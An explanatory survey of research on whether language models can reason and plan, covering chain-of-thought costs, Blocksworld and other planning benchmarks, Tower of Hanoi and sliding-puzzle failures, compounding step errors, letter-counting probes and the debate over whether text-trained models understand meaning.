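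Newer models can also do worse when they reason. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on individual characters, such as recognizing palindromes. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with reasoning off and 81.9% with it on. The setting made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B. The study suggests that on tasks a model can already do, a long chain of reasoning mainly adds variation in how the model presents its answer.

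Even where some reasoning helps, more isn't always better. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning chain, peaks and then declines. It also reports that models often reason too long about simple problems and too little about hard ones. On trivial questions, some write tens or hundreds of times as much as non-reasoning models, with almost no gain.

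This is consistent with the theorem that more steps allow a transformer to solve more problems, because the theorem concerns the best possible parameters. A trained model may have to write a longer chain of reasoning than any it was trained on. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes this situation mathematically and distinguishes errors that add up from errors that later steps amplify. When the training contexts were short, adding more written reasoning to the training data could make long reasoning worse before it eventually became stable.

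### Time and context length

A model can read a chain of 10,000 tokens in parallel, but it has to write the chain one token at a time because each pass depends on the tokens written before it. This dependence provides the extra depth, but it also makes the answer slow. At 100 tokens per second, writing the chain takes 100 seconds, and adding processors does not remove the wait for each token.

The computation needed for attention also grows with the square of the chain's length. Writing 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million comparisons between positions for each attention head in each layer, and writing 100,000 takes about 5 billion. The keys and values for the whole chain must stay in memory, and the prompt and chain together must fit in the model's context window.

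A polynomial number of steps can be far too many. For a prompt of n = 1,000 tokens, n² steps means a million tokens and n³ a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call running so many passes of a large model "likely intractable in practice". There is also a limit to how much the chain can be shortened. He and colleagues conjecture that tracking n shuffles reliably takes a number of tokens at least proportional to n / log n, but they have proved only that the number must keep growing as n does.

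In the repeated-hashing example, each of the 40,000 rounds of SHA-1 produces one new 32-bit number. A model that wrote down only these numbers, as eight hexadecimal digits each, would need 320,000 tokens if every digit took one token. At 100 tokens per second, this would take about 53 minutes, while a laptop does the same calculation in well under a second. A single wrong digit would also make the model's result wrong.

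## Can current models solve planning problems?

Repeated hashing takes many steps, but the procedure fixes each one in advance. In a planning problem, the model must also choose the steps, and a bad early choice may cause trouble only much later.

### A task with three blocks

The standard example is Blocksworld. Blocks A and B are on a table, and C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, take one off another block or stack one on another. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, the hand can pick up A only if the hand is empty, A is on the table and nothing is on A. The effect is that the hand holds A.

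| Action | State afterward |
|---|---|
| (start) | C on A; A and B on the table |
| Unstack C from A | hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| Pick up B | hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table |
| Pick up A | hand holds A; B on C |
| Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

Putting A on B as soon as A is free would achieve half the goal, but the hand would have to take A off again before it could move B.

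Li and Kingsford (2026), in *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, give a compact general definition. A problem has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T that gives the state each action leads to, a starting state s₀ and a test g that equals 1 for goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁ to aₙ, each of them possible when its turn comes, such that

s₁ = T(s₀, a₁), s₂ = T(s₁, a₂), …, sₙ = T(sₙ₋₁, aₙ) and g(sₙ) = 1

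A validator is a program that computes these states one by one. It rejects a plan, however sensible it sounds, if any action's preconditions do not hold or if the final state does not satisfy the goal. Researchers usually describe problems in a formal language called PDDL and check plans with a validator called VAL.

In Blocksworld, three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways, and ten in about 59 million. The problem is still easy if any valid plan will do, because one can put every block on the table and then build the towers, using at most four actions per block. Other planning problems have no such procedure, and probably no method solves all of them efficiently, because general planning is PSPACE-complete. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) point out in *SokoBench* that even Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, is PSPACE-complete. Classical planners, which search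 through possible actions using estimates of the distance to the goal, also fail on some problems, so it is fairer to compare language models with them than to expect perfection.

### From PlanBench to the first reasoning models

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues at Arizona State University built PlanBench, the best-known early test. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) explained in the *PlanBench* paper that most claims about planning rested on everyday tasks, where a model may retrieve a plan from its training text. PlanBench instead uses formal problems with checkable answers. Its main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks.

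In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 solved 34% of block-stacking problems when the prompt included one solved example, and 36% when the example also spelled out the state before and after each action. The researchers then replaced the names in the problems with misleading ones, so that "attack" might mean picking up a block and "feast" unstacking one. This would not affect a classical planner, because the preconditions and effects stayed the same, but GPT-4's score fell to 4%. With random strings as names, it fell to 2%. The researchers concluded that the model relied mainly on matching patterns. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models cannot plan by themselves but can propose plans for other programs to check.

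OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, did far better. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. When the goal was impossible, it still wrote a full plan 54% of the time. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem on the ordinary version. The group's follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), found a similar gap on Logistics, a package-delivery domain. There, o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the disguised ones.

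### 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) and updated it in 2026 with newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps.

Each model received the PDDL description, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. In a second round, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all names with random strings.

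| Planner or model | Solved, of 360 | Solved with names disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the general claim that language models cannot plan, if planning means producing valid plans for new problems. They also fit the theory that writing out intermediate steps lets models solve problems that need more computation than a single pass provides. The prompt asked for only the plan, so GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, had to write it without working anything out first. GPT-5 could reason beforehand and solved ten times as many tasks, although the two models also differ in other ways.

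Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners is less secure. The model did not win across the board:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Names disguised | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 16 | 15 | 31 |
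| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 34 | 33 |

Gemini's whole lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, two domains where the same few actions repeat many times. On the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any model did. Each model had one attempt per task, so a difference of 11 tasks may be partly luck.

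### Recognizing a problem in disguise

Recognizing the familiar problems behind the random names can't explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on disguised tasks. Corrêa and colleagues examined the model's reasoning and found that it consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, for example by noticing that the rules described pushing boxes on a grid. It never identified the other four domains. But it solved seven fewer tasks with the disguise than without it in each group of four domains.

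Many models still plan worse when familiar names are changed. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, 2026) gradually renamed the terms that describe Blocksworld states, such as "on" and "clear". The tested model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%, mostly because it wrote more malformed or impossible actions. However, they limited its answers to 2,048 tokens, which left little room to work out the new terms.

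Asking a model to translate disguised names into ordinary terms first can largely solve the problem. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), this raised the score of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on disguised problems from 60% to 98%. GPT-4 had reached only 10% on Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names, even when the prompt supplied the translation. Vocabulary was therefore not GPT-4's only difficulty, while o4-mini could evidently plan once it had recovered the meanings.

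### Length, cost and guarantees

The models in the 360-task test wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for the elevator domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536.

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. A classical planner also returns only valid plans, while a language model can return an invalid plan or miss one that exists. An external validator catches invalid plans but not missed ones. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in the LLM Era*, describe a shift toward having language models write planners rather than plan directly, for reliability and efficiency.

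The test also accepted any valid plan, not only a shortest one. Finding a shortest plan is usually harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception in a special family of Blocksworld problems. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 goal blocks, while a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit. The model used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the plan, which suggests it traced the towers one block at a time.

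But in these problems each tower held at most one goal block, so a solver could clear the towers separately and a simple formula gave the length of the shortest plan. Even then, Gemini found optimal plans for only 21% of the problems in the set with many goal blocks. When two goal blocks shared a tower, the share fell to 10%. A time limit of 60 seconds is also strict, since Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes.

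### Sliding tiles

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) reached a far more negative conclusion in November 2025, the same month that the first version of the 360-task test appeared. The study used the 8-puzzle, in which the goal is to put eight numbered tiles in order by sliding them around a 3-by-3 grid with one empty space. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, and none needs more than 31 moves, so a simple search program solves it easily.

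In one study, four models attempted 50 sliding-tile puzzles without tools: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-Thinking. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt demonstrated a simple search method and 8% when it gave only the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with one of the three prompts and none with the others, and Llama solved none. The models often lost track of the board and tried to slide a tile that was not next to the empty space.

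GPT-5-Thinking's score rose to 68% when it could continue from its last valid position and was given an explanation of its error and the number of moves still needed. The puzzles it solved this way took an average of 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and 49 moves each, although 21 moves would have been enough.

In a final experiment, a program listed the legal moves, the model picked one, and the program updated the board and prompted the model again. No model solved any puzzle. A run ended if the model returned to an earlier position, which happened in every GPT-5-Thinking run, 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro runs and 86% of Llama runs. GPT-5-mini mostly moved aimlessly until it reached the limit of 50 moves.

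Schepanowski and Ling see this as evidence of weak planning even when the model no longer has to work out which moves are legal. However, the prompt showed only the current board and the previous move. A model could not see its earlier plan or the positions it had already visited, so it had to plan from scratch up to 50 times. The failures in the ordinary test, where the model wrote the whole solution at once, are better evidence of weak planning.

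### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5, so better models cannot fully explain the difference between their results. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 45% of the competition tasks but almost none of the sliding puzzles.

The tasks differ in how much one part of a solution disturbs another. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by first putting every block on the table, out of the way. In the 8-puzzle, placing one tile often means moving others that were already in position. Similarly, pushing one box in Sokoban can block another, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only a third of the Sokoban tasks.

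The way a problem is written probably matters too. PDDL names every object and place, so a model can copy names instead of working out positions on a grid. Monti and colleagues tested three reasoning models, including GPT-5-mini, on Sokoban corridors that required almost no planning, with one box and only one direction to push it. Accuracy still fell once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and the researchers attribute most errors to miscounting identical squares. A model can therefore fail a 30-move puzzle and still write a valid plan of several hundred steps in a domain where it doesn't need to count.

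### Models released since

By October 2026 the best models could solve much larger sliding puzzles, at least of a favorable kind. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, Cheng and Ling (2026) tested seven models on 320 boards of 4 by 4 squares, some with blocked squares. The shortest solution for each board took between 10 and 40 moves. Each model had three attempts per board, again without tools, and had to give the whole solution at once.

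OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached the goal in all 960 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 84% and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 in 56%. The prompt asked for a shortest solution, but Astra found one only 27% of the time and Opus 5.5 only 10%. On additional boards that needed 50 or 60 moves, Astra again always reached the goal, but used an average of 71 more moves than necessary.

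Cheng and Ling chose boards that can be solved using only moves that bring a tile closer to its place. Most sliding puzzles also require temporarily moving some tiles away from their places, which is much of why they are hard. The perfect scores therefore show that these models can keep track of a board over dozens of moves, but not how well they would do on random boards.

Puzzles in which several objects move at once remain difficult for current models. In November 2026, Li, Lin and colleagues tested nine models on pictures of railway puzzles in *Seeing Is Not Planning*. The model must add track so that every car reaches the engine in the right order without a collision, and a simulator then moves all the cars at once. On 200 hard puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% at the first attempt and 59.5% within five attempts, after seeing pictures of each failure. GPT-6 Astra solved 19.5% and 39.5%,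 and no other model solved more than 10%. On a set of 1,000 mostly easier puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 91% within five attempts.

Collisions, cars arriving in the wrong order and other conflicts between cars caused 59% of GPT-6.1 Sol's first failures on the hard set. Tests on a weaker model, GPT-6.1 Terra, help separate planning from state tracking. Given a correct layout as text, Terra predicted all four future states it was asked about in 91% of cases, but only 23% of its own first layouts for the same puzzles worked. Of Terra's 417 first revisions, 175 removed the fault that the simulator had shown, but only 43 solved the puzzle, because most of the others caused a new failure elsewhere on the track.

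## Why do models still fail when a problem gets longer or is reworded?

The railway puzzles are hard because the cars get in each other's way. Models also fail on problems where every step is simple and only the number of steps grows. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length, but the method stays the same.

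Some models also fail when a problem is the same length but has unfamiliar wording or an irrelevant detail. Most failures of both kinds have causes other than the fixed computation in a forward pass, although critics often attribute them to it.

### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured how the accuracy of reasoning models changes as puzzles grow. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a version of Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each color. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

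The main models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens. The researchers compared them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning and with DeepSeek-V3, which is similar to DeepSeek-R1 but doesn't reason before answering. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, every model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about eight or nine disks.

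As the puzzles approached this size, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were far below their token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The number of moves also didn't predict which puzzles a model could solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it could not get three actors and their agents across the river, which takes 11. It usually went wrong around the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data may have included few large River Crossing puzzles.

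### The objections and Apple's reply

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, raised three objections. The first is that the full answer can be too long for the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks, but 13 disks take about 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models also broke off and wrote that they were stopping to avoid a long answer.

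The second objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple had included such puzzles and counted it as a failure when models didn't solve them. Third, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen notes that there were too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions.

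The objection about River Crossing is plainly right, but the other two don't explain the main result. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short. But Apple checked the answers with a simulator and found wrong moves early on, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so writing it shows that a model knows the method, but not that it could carry out the 32,767 moves itself.

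In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs. They also tested whether the randomness in choosing each token causes the errors. With the usual randomness, DeepSeek-R1 had solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles. It solved none when it always chose the most likely token, so the wrong moves were often the ones it rated most likely.

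Critics had also argued that giving models the method for the Tower of Hanoi adds nothing, because they already know it. Shojaee and colleagues replied that supplying a method for Checker Jumping didn't help either. But that method tries every possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so a model following it still has to search for the solution. The result therefore shows little about whether models can carry out known steps.

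Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through the Tower of Hanoi in short stages, each starting from the current position. This kept every answer short, but the model still failed with about eight or more disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure in the puzzle.

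Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got very different results on River Crossing when they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. A large puzzle can be easy if repeating the same few moves solves it.

Newer models fail in less regular ways. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro failed there, but it solved logical satisfiability problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. If a shortage of computation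 per pass caused these failures, we would expect the same models to fail first on most puzzles. Differences in training are a more likely explanation, although some attempts failed because the model never finished its answer.

### How small errors add up

LeCun's formula for accumulating errors applies to steps as well as tokens. Under the same assumptions, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this to calculate the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to s:

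H = ln(s) / ln(p)

LeCun used the formula to argue against language models, but it also implies that small gains in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693. This tenfold increase comes from a gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up in a test of single steps.

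The following table applies the formula to the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

Even a constant error rate thus produces what looks like a sudden collapse, because each disk doubles the number of moves.

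But a constant error rate per move doesn't fit Apple's results. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time must get about 99.8% of its moves right. At that rate it would solve eight disks about 66% of the time, and the models did far worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also got past move 100 without an error with 10 disks, but made its first error before move 50 with 12. So the error rate per move must rise with the size of the puzzle.

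### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how error rates change during a long task that needs no planning. The prompt assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

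Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop was not simply due to earlier errors carrying over into later totals.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the history contained more errors. Larger models handled long conversations better, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. This is probably because training on ordinary text teaches a model to continue in the same way, so after many wrong answers it tends to give another.

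Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this problem. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer regardless of what came before. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, because the prompt no longer contained their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing earlier turns from the prompt also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation.

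Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in Apple's study had the right plan, since they followed it for many moves, and failed only in carrying it out. This is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi but less convincing for River Crossing, where the models went wrong after a few moves and had no simple routine to follow.

### Two longer tests from 2026

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of steps from 5 to 50 in three tasks. In the first, the model follows a 3-by-3 grid of numbers through rotations and shifts. In the second, it tracks seven variables as their values change. In the third, ten parties form new alliances and rivalries, and after each one the model works out what follows for all the other parties, given rules such as that an ally's ally is also an ally. The models wrote down the state after every step.

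Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the variables. Its fitted accuracy was 98.7% per step, and it gave the right answer 55% of the time after 50 steps, close to the 52% the formula predicts. On the alliances, its fitted accuracy was 86.3% per step. At that rate, the formula predicts 23% success after ten steps, but the model achieved only 5%. The five models together failed 1,953 of 2,000 attempts at this task.

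Chapra and colleagues suggest that the transformer's architecture causes the failure on alliances, though they stress that they haven't proved it. The evidence is weak. One new alliance can affect many of the 45 pairs of parties, so a single step takes much more work than changing one variable. The format of the prompt also mattered. Claude's score at 15 steps rose from zero to 20%, based on 20 attempts, when the prompt labeled each party's position. Above all, the study included only older models and none that specialize in reasoning.

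The researchers also compared each written step with the correct one. In 14.5% of all correct answers, the model had made an error in an earlier step. On the alliances, more than half of Claude's correct answers contained such an error, so even its low score there overstates how well it followed the steps.

*LongCoT*, a benchmark from 2026, contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Leading models can manage each step by itself, but the steps depend on one another, and a solution can take tens or hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. At the benchmark's release, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%.

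A model can score this low even if it is highly accurate on each step. A model with 97.7% accuracy per step would solve about 10% of problems with 100 independent steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy would solve about 90%. The two models tested date from late 2025, so these scores may be well out of date for the best models now.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

*Faith and Fate*, the 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri's team that reported GPT-4's poor multiplication results, also tested models on logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. The team represented each problem as a graph linking each intermediate result to the results it depends on. Accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew.

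They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplication problems. It then solved new problems of the same sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included written steps. Models were more likely to answer a problem correctly when the training data contained some of the same partial calculations. Dziri's team concluded that the models were piecing together fragments of familiar calculations rather than applying a general method.

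Reasoning models have raised this limit considerably but have not removed it. In informal tests by the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, o1 multiplied numbers of up to about nine digits with decent accuracy in 2024, and o3-mini reached about 13 digits in early 2025. Both did worse on longer numbers.

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper by several of the Apple researchers who wrote *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested rewording more directly. The researchers turned 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on these versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o lost less than one percentage point. The lower scores suggest that the models had seen some of the originals in training.

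Adding an irrelevant detail had a much larger effect. In one problem, the task was to find how many kiwis someone picked over three days, five of which were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and even o1-preview lost about 17. School problems rarely include numbers that don't matter, so a model that has learned to use every number usually gets them right.

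Models have since become less dependent on familiar wording, at least in planning. When the names in the 360 planning tasks were disguised, the number of tasks solved fell far less for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.

### Counting the same letter

The Stanford University study *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, May 2026) combines both kinds of change. The researchers asked 126 versions of language models to count, without tools, how many times a letter appears in a list such as "a, a, a, a". The symbols in the list can vary, and the researchers made the list longer until a model's average error reached 5% of the list's length.

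Every model failed at lengths far below the amount of text it can accept, usually abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, counted correctly up to a certain length and then gave round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far away. For several models, using a different letter or separator changed the length at which they failed, so they cannot be relying on one general method of counting.

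Dai and Fan examined the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model that made its first error at 27 items. While the model counted correctly, its activation along one direction increased with the count. This pattern disappeared at the length where its answers went wrong. Dai and Fan then replaced the activations for a ten-item list with activations from lists of other lengths. Doing this in the middle layers changed the model's answer, so the model uses this information to count.

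Reasoning models often wrote several times as much as their ordinary counterparts but could count only slightly further, and some did worse. Dai and Fan conclude that extra reasoning cannot recover a count the model lost while reading the list. The task may also be unusually hard to do in writing because all the items look the same. In a long text with distinct items, a model can find its place by looking for the last one it copied.

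Dai and Fan present the results as evidence that models cannot reliably follow rules, and they call for architectures with recurrence or external memory. But they also say the cause of the failures is unresolved. Counting is in TC0, and a model with 62 layers certainly has enough depth to count to 27. Limited numerical precision, which they list as a possible cause, is a more plausible explanation for failures on long lists, but it cannot easily explain a failure at 27.

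### Which failures come from fixed computation?

The failures above have at least four possible causes, and only one of them follows directly from the fixed number of layers in a forward pass.

| Cause | Clear example | Does fixed computation per pass explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little depth | Repeated hashing with no written steps | Yes, if there is no shortcut |
| Small errors, repeated | A running total over many turns | Indirectly |
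| Reliance on familiar patterns | Subtracting the five small kiwis | No |
| Limits on output | Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks | Indirectly |

If a lack of depth causes a failure, writing out the steps should help. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues seems to show this. They gave models a whole list of words in one turn and asked for the total of the numbers the words stood for. Without written steps, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100.

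However, a shallow circuit can add a long list of numbers, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task can in theory be done in parallel. The models had most likely just not learned a parallel method, as with the shuffles whose order makes no difference.

Depth also cannot explain the failures in the Tower of Hanoi. In the shortest solution, every other move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs. Each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model can find where a disk is by looking up that disk's last move in its own answer. Each move therefore requires only a little computation, and a model that has made 40 correct moves has shown that it can do that computation.

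Fixed computation contributes to these failures indirectly, because it forces a model to write out a deep calculation as a long series of tokens. Each additional token is another chance for an error and uses up some of the space for the answer. A conventional program also works step by step, but its error rate per step is practically zero.

In a preliminary test, Sinha and colleagues found that running a model several times and taking the most common answer helped only slightly. It should help a great deal if the errors are random and independent. DeepSeek-R1 also failed when it always chose the most likely token. Together, these results suggest that many errors are systematic. For example, a model may tend to produce a familiar sequence of moves where the puzzle requires a different one.

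The differences between models are also too large to come from a limit they all share. With reasoning on, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three date from 2025, and none of their developers has announced a move away from a fixed number of layers.

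## Does a model that reasons correctly understand?

When GPT-5 adds 2,000 numbers correctly, most people would say that it has reasoned. Some critics disagree, and others accept that such models reason but deny that they understand anything. Konstantine Arkoudas's *GPT-4 Can't Reason* defines reasoning as drawing conclusions from information and, more importantly, justifying them. Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) defines understanding as working out what a speaker intends to communicate. A system could do well by one definition and badly by the other, so whether it reasons and whether it understands are separate questions.

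### Learning from text alone

Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to convey. Understanding e means recovering i. A model trained only on text receives expressions but no intents, so they conclude that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it gets.

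Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, but it can still pass as B by replying, "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a model from 2019, which generated the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!"

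A second thought experiment uses Java, a programming language. Suppose a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of what any program outputs. Asking the model to run a program would be unfair, and the thought experiment is meant to show why. Nothing in the model's training connects the code to what the code does.

This is a good reason to doubt that a pure text predictor understands, but today's leading chatbots are trained to do more than predict text. Reasoning models train on problems where a program checks their answers, many models train on images, and developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. Bender and Koller say that their argument does not apply to systems trained on tasks that label how pieces of text relate. They also concede that real Java code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner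 equipped to interpret these tests could conceivably learn what Java means.

The argument has a weakness even for pure text. Bender and Koller say the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say. But even without knowing what "coconut" refers to, the octopus might infer from the messages how things on the islands behave, and use that to answer messages it has never encountered.

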